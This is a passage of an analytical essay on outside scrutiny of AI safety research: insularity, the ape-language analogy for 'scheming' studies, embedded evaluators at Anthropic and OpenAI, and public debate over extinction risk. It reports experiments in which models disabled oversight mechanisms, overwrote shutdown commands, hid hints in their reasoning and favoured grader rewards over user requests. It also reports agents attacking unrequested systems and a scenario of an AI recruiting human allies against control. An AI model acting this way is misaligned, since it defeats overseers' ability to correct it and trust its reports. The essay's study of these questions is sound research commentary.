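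People inside the field have also criticized it. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight said the field was too insular and nine said it relied too much on theoretical argument. Of those eight, two thought safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, objected to the idea that there is a fixed list of "human values" on which everyone agrees. Social scientists tend to think norms emerge from people's dealings with one another. Her objection is very close to Longino's point, since an engineer who takes the list for granted will look for better ways to teach it to a machine rather than ask whether it exists.

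These counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with every person. The sample included no one from MIRI, an organisation several respondents criticised, and everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews also left out people who had stayed away from the field because they found it closed.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about one kind of outside knowledge, research on human subjects. Respondents of all kinds generally agreed that such research produces valuable evidence about AI's harms, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less often with other disciplines. The most common obstacles were practical, such as time, money and finding participants, so researchers who neglect a method are not always hostile to it. Nearly 71% of the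 respondents worked in universities, and the team recruited mainly through one multidisciplinary conference. Technical staff at AI companies rarely attend such events and may well be less interested in human subjects research than this sample was.

The same paper describes a neighbouring field that suffered from this kind of neglect. Researchers in explainable AI spent years building tools that show users why a system gave a certain answer, because they assumed that these explanations would help people make better decisions. When others tested this on actual users, explanations sometimes made people rely on the system too much and decide worse. The engineers would not have learned this by improving their tools further, because their measures did not include users' decisions.

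Navaie examined ten alignment papers for five features, including whether each one cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. None did. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 11% of the time.

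The result also calls for caution because Navaie coded all ten papers himself while proposing a code of practice that requires independent verification. He is extending the sample to at least 30 papers with a second coder. The measure is severe too, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. A fairer test would follow each paper for a few years and look for replications. The field did well on another of his measures, since nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some substance.

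AI safety researchers have practical reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, when David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Peer review in computer science is also slow and often poor, and some reviewers pass the work to ChatGPT. But staying away from these venues has drawbacks that insiders may not see. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, keep rediscovering methods that already exist.

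### Chimpanzees and scheming models

One critique of a safety agenda shows the value of a different starting point, in this case the attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme, and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported more than 1,000 signs from a gorilla called Koko. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to talking with apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter.

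Terrace then recorded all of Nim's exchanges with the trainers and counted the signs, which his colleagues had not done. The videos showed the trainers unknowingly prompting the right answers, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had unknowingly signalled the horse to stop tapping its hoof. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Nim had probably learned that signing a lot brought food sooner. After Terrace published, funders abandoned the field.

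Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, risks failing as ape-language research did. They blame that failure on excitement about an astonishing idea, weak protection against the researchers' own hopes, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language and what else might explain the signing. They see similar habits in the scheming literature. A small, overlapping group of authors from a close-knit community writes most of the papers, and people who sincerely fear AI may be inclined to read malice into its behaviour.

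The critics work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They distinguish a model's capability (whether it can do something) from its propensity (whether it tends to do it unprompted). A model that gives wrong answers when told to hide dangerous knowledge has shown the capability but not the propensity.

In one well-known experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then came across documents showing that their developers wanted something different, and they had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. Some disabled it. The researchers called this scheming, but the models may simply have been following the instruction. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how strongly the instruction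 is worded and see whether the behaviour goes away.

People also disagree about how to interpret a model's written reasoning. In another experiment, researchers gave a model hints about the right answers to test questions. The model often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. Some readers have taken this as an attempt to deceive. It could equally mean that the written reasoning was never a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. In that case, omitting the hint is no more deceptive than a person failing to mention an influence they did not notice.

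Obedience cannot explain every result. In one study, researchers asked models to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems, and some overwrote the shutdown command despite explicit instructions not to. A strong habit of finishing tasks might explain this.

The analogy with apes has limits too. An experimenter can run a language model thousands of times with and without a one-line change to the prompt, which nobody could do with Washoe. The study in which models hid dangerous knowledge did include control instructions. A single striking case is also more useful in safety research than it was in linguistics. "Water bird" could not show that Washoe had grammar, but one confirmed case of a model disabling its oversight shows that this can happen, and an engineer would want to prevent it whatever the motive. The motive still affects the remedy, since better instructions would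 fix excessive obedience but do little about a model with aims of its own.

The evidence has also changed since July 2025, when Summerfield and colleagues thought it too weak for strong claims in either direction. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a wave of misalignment incidents, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training. Experiments have come closer to what the critics asked for. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to compare versions of a model from different stages of training, and found that later versions increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users asked for. Because the earlier versions serve as a baseline, the comparison measures a trend and does not depend on one alarming transcript.

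Terrace was an insider who had badly wanted the opposite result. He changed his mind because he had a complete record and a more mundane hypothesis to test against it. A safety group can keep such a record and test such hypotheses without recruiting outsiders, though someone who doesn't share its fears is more likely to think of the mundane hypothesis.

### Whose misunderstanding?

Critics and insiders may also disagree about whether any scrutiny took place. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on alignment, has complained that the forum LessWrong seems designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His main example was his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows it and the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell meant the model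 as a precise language for describing alignment problems, especially ones that people could probably solve. In his experience, people from the forum treated it as a proposed solution, argued that its assumptions were false, and dismissed it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the forum had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the idea, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought it had received more attention than it deserved. People had treated it as a solution because Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, was promoting it publicly as the way to build AI. In Habryka's view, nobody had properly answered the forum's main objection. Hadfield-Menell had not posted there to correct the misunderstanding. He said he had explained it to many members in person and did not expect a fair hearing on the site.

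A third participant, Lawrence Chan, who knew both communities, thought each side was partly right. Hadfield-Menell had explained the purpose of the model to him several times, starting around 2017, but Chan had never written the explanation up. Rohin Shah had explained it clearly on the forum, and Chan took the need for that explanation as a sign that the misunderstanding was common. Chan also blamed MIRI for treating the work uncharitably, and agreed that Russell's public claims were stronger than most of Russell's own group would have made.

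By Longino's conditions, the trouble was that the two sides did not share standards. The forum offered a place for criticism, and its members responded to it. But Hadfield-Menell thought that a theorist should be free to work out what follows from a simplified assumption, and that a paper's claims are the ones printed in it. His critics wanted to know whether the assumption was true of dangerous AI, and they counted Russell's public statements as part of the claim. People cannot settle that kind of disagreement, even in hundreds of comments, until somebody points it out.

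Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four in five professional researchers would have an experience like his. Nobody has checked, but it would be fairly easy to ask academics who posted on the forum once and never returned. A survey of active researchers would miss these people.

### Reviews under confidentiality

A group that fears the consequences of publishing its work, as MIRI did, can still show it to selected outsiders. The commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report involved no secrets, but AI companies have since tried getting outside reviews of documents they will not publish in full.

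Anthropic gave the evaluator METR an unredacted report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's argument and what the public version left out. METR judged the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of another Anthropic report and recommended the first, which covered the report as METR had originally received it. Publishing the first version is useful because readers who have only the final one can't see the mistakes that the company corrected along the way.

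A reviewer's contract with the company affects how much weight readers should give a favourable review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still mislead readers, because they see only the published reviews. If three of ten reviews are harsh and a company blocks two of them, the public will see one harsh review and seven favourable ones, and will think harsh findings are less than half as common as they are.

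Companies can also disclose different amounts to different people. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile openness with protecting commercial secrets and information that could help someone do harm. He also wants a set procedure for deciding disputes about dangerous information. Without one, the group that wants to keep a result secret decides alone whether the secrecy is justified.

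An assessment from autumn 2026 shows how graded disclosure works and where it can fall short. METR examined internal Anthropic data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

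Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is more than MIRI's donors knew in 2019. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers with different assumptions might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, which she called highly commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. In the disputed findings, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October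 2025. METR also estimated, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research caused most of the acceleration.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, had argued for a stricter standard in September. She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers need to trust only that the investigators aren't lying and can judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in an AI company's success could join the discussion, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. She thought a METR report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face nearly met this standard, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The redacted assessment of Anthropic falls well short of it, at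 least for its most informative evidence.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and much depends on procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether anyone monitors everywhere it runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with some of the access staff have.

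Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic also works on more limited terms with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

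A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

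| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gets in** | Six people from METR; SecureBio and Accenture with less access | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **What they can see** | Much of what an employee can | What their agreed scope covers, from a secure space on site |
| **Who can publish** | METR, without a veto; the other evaluators have narrower rights | Each assessor, independently |
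| **What the company can remove or delay** | Confidential information; METR can say so, and say whether its findings depended on it | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for delays |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but was glad that credible assessors were doing valuable work that nobody had forced the company to allow.

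The difference in access is probably the most important. An assessor with a fixed scope can answer the question the company agreed to, while one who can browse internal documents freely may discover that it was the wrong question. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine. The advantage of OpenAI's scheme is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot than one team of six.

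Delays to publication are harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the seven principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September included time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that one of the company's tests doesn't measure what it should, because outsiders relying on the test would want to know immediately. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. By that reckoning, even a short delay could mean that the company has a newer model by the time the report is published.

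The terms "confidential" and "narrow" have no obvious limits. Anthropic's October announcement allowed for narrow redactions, and three weeks later METR reported that most of its best evidence was missing. Redactions can be narrow and still remove most of the best evidence if the confidential facts are the informative ones, as they probably are when the question is how fast a company's research is going. Assessors will find it easier to publish evidence about behaviour, such as how often a model cheats, than about the methods that give a company its lead.

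### Systems, claims and assumptions

Embedded assessors mostly examine a company's systems and its claims about them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That correction is valuable, but it assumes that the threshold is in the right place and concerns the right danger.

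Some of this work does test an agenda's assumptions. Supporters of iterative alignment, for example, count on models finding it hard to deceive their trainers. Apollo Research plans to ask whether training at OpenAI gives models a reason to subvert their own alignment, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when the company uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If training does encourage subversion and nobody could detect it, the problem lies with the company's main approach to safety, not just one of its models. Transluce's review could likewise show that reassuring test results were never strong evidence of safety.

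Assessors cannot check other assumptions, however much access they have. They cannot find out whether methods that work on present models will work on much stronger ones, which is the question that divides MIRI from most of the field. An assessor working in OpenAI's offices also has no special insight into whether takeover is the most important danger.

The assessors' backgrounds also limit what they are likely to question. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. These are sensible rules against bribery, but they don't address shared beliefs. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from organisations linked to effective altruism. Their experience helps them know where to look and recognise a misleading test, but it may also lead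 them to share the assumptions of the staff they assess. OpenAI has recommended outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", but on Longino's view, assessors who think like the staff provide only part of that protection.

Cotra's proposal would help somewhat. She observes that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence, as scientists do. They could then test hypotheses that the company has never considered. Whether they would do so still depends on who they are, and few people outside the field have the skills to work inside an AI company.

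Reviewing assumptions requires much less access. A philosopher, an economist or a sceptical forecaster can ask why a company expects its methods to keep working, or what it would expect to observe if they were about to fail, without seeing a model's training data. They do need a clear statement of the company's reasoning, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI still had no public alignment agenda. The company could publish one without revealing commercial secrets, and pay several people who disagree with it to explain in public what they think is wrong.

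## Taking the argument to the public

Researchers who argue in public may want to correct their own views, persuade others, or give the people affected a say, and they can succeed at one of these while failing at the rest. For example, a company that paid people to criticise its safety plan in public might learn that the plan was flawed. It might also win over some of the audience, or give people who would live with the consequences a chance to object.

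Public debate can serve one purpose without serving others. A good speaker can persuade a thousand people of something false, a researcher can learn from a sharp question at a lecture that changes no one else's mind, and a government can ask citizens how much risk they will accept without changing anyone's view of how large the risk is. Shlegeris's claim that public discussion would hardly change MIRI's beliefs is therefore an objection only to debate meant to correct MIRI. The small shifts among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debates also don't show that a general audience would be as hard to persuade.

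### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

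Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys.

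The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because the ranges were so wide that the median could hardly have moved by less.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
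|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and also raised their estimate.

Newcomers became more confident as well as more worried. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 among those who had known a little about the subject, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Before the event, people who knew more gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew less, but afterwards they gave lower ones. If the self-described experts are the better judges, the event may have moved newcomers away from the better-informed view.

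That conclusion would rest on very few people, since only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had read a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. Nobody checked whether the ten were experts, either.

The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and was unusually worried from the start. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered nearly the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed.

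The half of the audience missing from the results may have reacted differently. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was only about three points. Some respondents may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, were the study's two authors, so they were measuring the success of their own event. They did report the unflattering result for experts. They did not survey the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

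The survey shows that an hour of discussion can persuade people who are new to the subject, but it did not measure whether Soares had learned anything.

### The Munk Debate

An earlier audience moved slightly the other way. In June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds.

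Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so people voted later by email. The number who did is unknown, and a swing this small could simply reflect who replied.

Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But a swing measures only the net change. If 9 percent of each side had changed their minds, the motion would have lost six percentage points and gained three. The motion had more supporters than opponents to begin with, so we would expect this result if the two teams had been equally persuasive.

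At Harvard, one advocate answered a moderator's questions, while the Munk audience heard two opposing teams with equal time. The results may have differed because of the format, the audiences, or the three years of AI progress between the events. How much an audience changes its mind depends partly on who is speaking, so it is a poor guide to who is right.

### The case for speaking openly

MIRI turned to the public after losing most of its hope that technical research would succeed in time. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI thought a compromise would not prevent extinction. So it wanted lawmakers to understand the danger for themselves, and hoped to also reach the advisers and voters they listen to.

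Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. MIRI replied that plenty of other groups were already trying diplomacy, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that nobody would take drastic measures without hearing the full argument. MIRI admitted that it was new to public outreach and found it hard to measure what its articles and interviews achieved.

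Most of MIRI's material for officials and voters would be introductory, and MIRI did not expect the general public to correct its mistakes. It wanted to keep talking to technical people partly to put itself "on trial", and thought only they could hold it to a high standard.

The strategy itself drew similar criticism on a specialist forum. One reader complained that MIRI made no distinctive predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe, so nobody could test its theory in time. Another replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. A third pointed out that scientists who forecast the climate in 2100 also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear before impact.

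MIRI's defenders had a better example in human flight, which people could foresee by watching birds long before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like. But this example supports only the claim that superintelligence is possible. The claim that it would kill everyone is about how it would behave, and anyone who makes that claim should be able to describe milder versions of that behaviour.

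*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) addressed people who work at AI companies to make AI safer, but privately think the race between those companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. It argued that they should say so publicly, because if they stay silent, outsiders cannot tell how widely insiders share the concern, and people who join the companies for other reasons have an alibi. Bagiński and Buteau wanted the safety community to praise employees who spoke out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who did not.

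Some employees agreed, at least in part. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable thought that a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course, and said that expressing such views inside the company had few negative consequences. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind rejected the advice. This researcher thought a ban was politically infeasible and expected public statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce the speaker's influence on safety inside the company. The researcher added that employees might also stay silent because they disagreed, and that critics should consider this before assuming corruption.

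The same researcher said that an employee who causes bad publicity in an interview will probably not be allowed to give another, and that company press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher considered this normal for a large company, and thought listeners should assume that its representatives were not fully speaking their minds. A supporter of speaking out replied that several elected officials had taken the lack of public calls to stop as a sign that the companies did not really believe their own warnings. If the researcher's description is right, those officials were treating the effect of press policies as evidence about risk.

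### What public argument can cost

Speakers with little time have to leave out parts of the argument. MIRI planned a short popular book and a separate online reference for the details the book would omit. People who read only the book will know the conclusion but may not know which step of the argument to doubt. When Carlsmith divided the case for AI risk into six claims, his reviewers accepted some and rejected others. Someone who has heard only that AI may kill everyone can't judge the claims separately in this way.

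Public work also takes time from research. In 2024 MIRI was short of Yudkowsky's time, energy and endurance, and was looking for another spokesperson. Hiring writers leaves researchers more time, but MIRI wanted the first few it hired to already share its perspective. That probably helped them explain its views accurately, but it made them less likely to notice flaws in those views.

Campaigners may also make AI safety a partisan issue. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes the politics that AI safety cannot avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It advises campaigners not to volunteer their hobby politics, because doing so damages the credibility of the whole movement. The advice is sensible, although the paper doesn't measure the damage. Following it also can't keep AI safety itself from becoming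 partisan, because people who disagree about regulation in general will disagree about licensing AI.

Frightening people can have worse effects. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the motive for an attack to the same writing about AI doom that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. It suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

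Public positions are hard to retract, especially for an organisation that has hired staff and raised money to promote them. Few outsiders had any stake in MIRI's closed projects, so it could announce in 2020 that they had failed. Announcing that a worldwide shutdown was unnecessary would be much harder. Some people change their positions in public, as Karnofsky did on AI risk, but he was moving towards the views of the people he increasingly worked with. There is little systematic evidence on how often public commitment keeps researchers from admitting a mistake.

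### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A common objection to public warnings about extinction from AI, and one that can be checked against data, is that they draw attention and money away from harms AI is already doing. Critics raised it in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and several such warnings. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against existing harms, said that October that talk of hypothetical dangers diverted resources and legislative attention.

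Later that year, an analyst who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction looked for signs of this. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of warnings than before it. Their organisations did not seem to have more trouble raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year.

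Google search data gave mostly the same result. With general interest in AI held constant, more interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright, but the analyst found no clear effect for most other topics. The analyst admitted that the statistical model left out other likely influences. There was also some evidence for the other side, since three of the four sessions on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk.

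These figures make a large and immediate crowding-out effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Overall interest in AI was growing so fast that attention to present harms could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the warnings. Grantmakers also take time to change their priorities, and the data end in 2023. The analyst eventually decided that the question mattered less than it seemed, because people who agreed about the size of each danger would have little to argue about.

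### Whose risk is it?

The public might have a right to take part even if it could teach researchers nothing. In a 2021 critique of research on existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field's most influential approach combined the study of extinction with a particular set of moral views, including a vision of a technologically transformed future that most people do not share. As a result, they argued, a small, unrepresentative group was settling assumptions about risks that everyone faced. They wanted the field to become more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic.

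The argument for public debate applies most clearly to judgements of value. Suppose an expert estimates that developing AI quickly would bring cures for major diseases ten years sooner but carry a 5% risk of extinction. Other experts are best placed to judge whether 5% is right. But knowing how neural networks work does not qualify anyone to decide whether earlier cures are worth the risk, and the people who will bear that risk have a claim to be heard.

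A vote cannot establish whether an alignment method will work, and voters who know little about AI may choose badly even by their own standards. These are reasons to give voters good information and leave technical questions to people who can test the answers, but they don't justify letting researchers or companies decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Neither the Harvard event nor the Munk Debate gave the public a say in that decision, since both audiences were self-selected and nobody was bound to act on their answers.

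Cremer and Kemp described the paper as the most emotionally draining they had ever written. They wrote 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose expecting them to be sceptical. They said they had lost collaborators, mentors and friends. Some senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them and their institutions funding, and some people tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. The reviewers who reacted worst tended to be those who identified most strongly with the movement. Other reviewers, including many effective altruists, disagreed respectfully and improved the paper.

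Some objectors had told them that the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the approach they attacked was not dominant or did not exist. After they went public, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear what had happened. He offered to fund detailed critiques of the movement's ideas and asked interested readers to contact him.

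Only Cremer and Kemp's side of the private conversations is public, and they said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, though even unjustified fears can silence people. Many effective altruists privately thanked them for saying things that they would not have dared to write themselves. MacAskill's offer could help these people if they believed it and were willing to depend on the same donors for their next job. Cremer wanted larger changes, including more independent sources of money, protection for whistle-blowers and wider control over how funds are distributed.

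### Warnings from inside the industry

By late 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI came from the people building it. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

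Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, notes that the essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that other company leaders soon backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, so he was asking for much less than MIRI or Bagiński and Buteau.

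Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had already led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. Quartz had described an earlier essay of his as partly a "positioning statement". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and argued that bank examiners work only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

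The November essay partly answers this by proposing that the law require evaluators. But Karpf's main complaint was that an AI company should not shape the system that regulates it, and the outline of this law still came from an AI company. Amodei had written that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation. How much say society gets will depend on whether lawmakers treat his outline as one proposal among several.

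*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers a cruder form of the charge, that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or keep out competitors. Alexander pointed out that many experts without a company to promote are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Other people risked their own money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who could have lost about $2 million when he left OpenAI. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Alexander also thought such a plot would be a very stupid way to make money.

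This is strong evidence against the idea that company leaders made up their fears. It does not rebut Karpf, who had already granted that Amodei was sincere, because a person can honestly fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. Sincere warnings can also be wrong. LeCun, who runs an AI company too, says he is not worried, and he may be just as sincere.

Paul Christiano's position is harder to attribute to commercial interest. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) describes the lectures as bringing leading safety researchers to a public audience. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports him saying that if development continued as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". According to *OpenAI board member puts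 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano wanted AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms immediately. That position seems unlikely to promote OpenAI, although he was speaking as a private citizen in his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

Christiano also gave a reason for explaining the danger before a crisis. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thought an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between them. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. People who had already heard the arguments might find this easier to judge, but they would also need a way to check what officials and companies told them.

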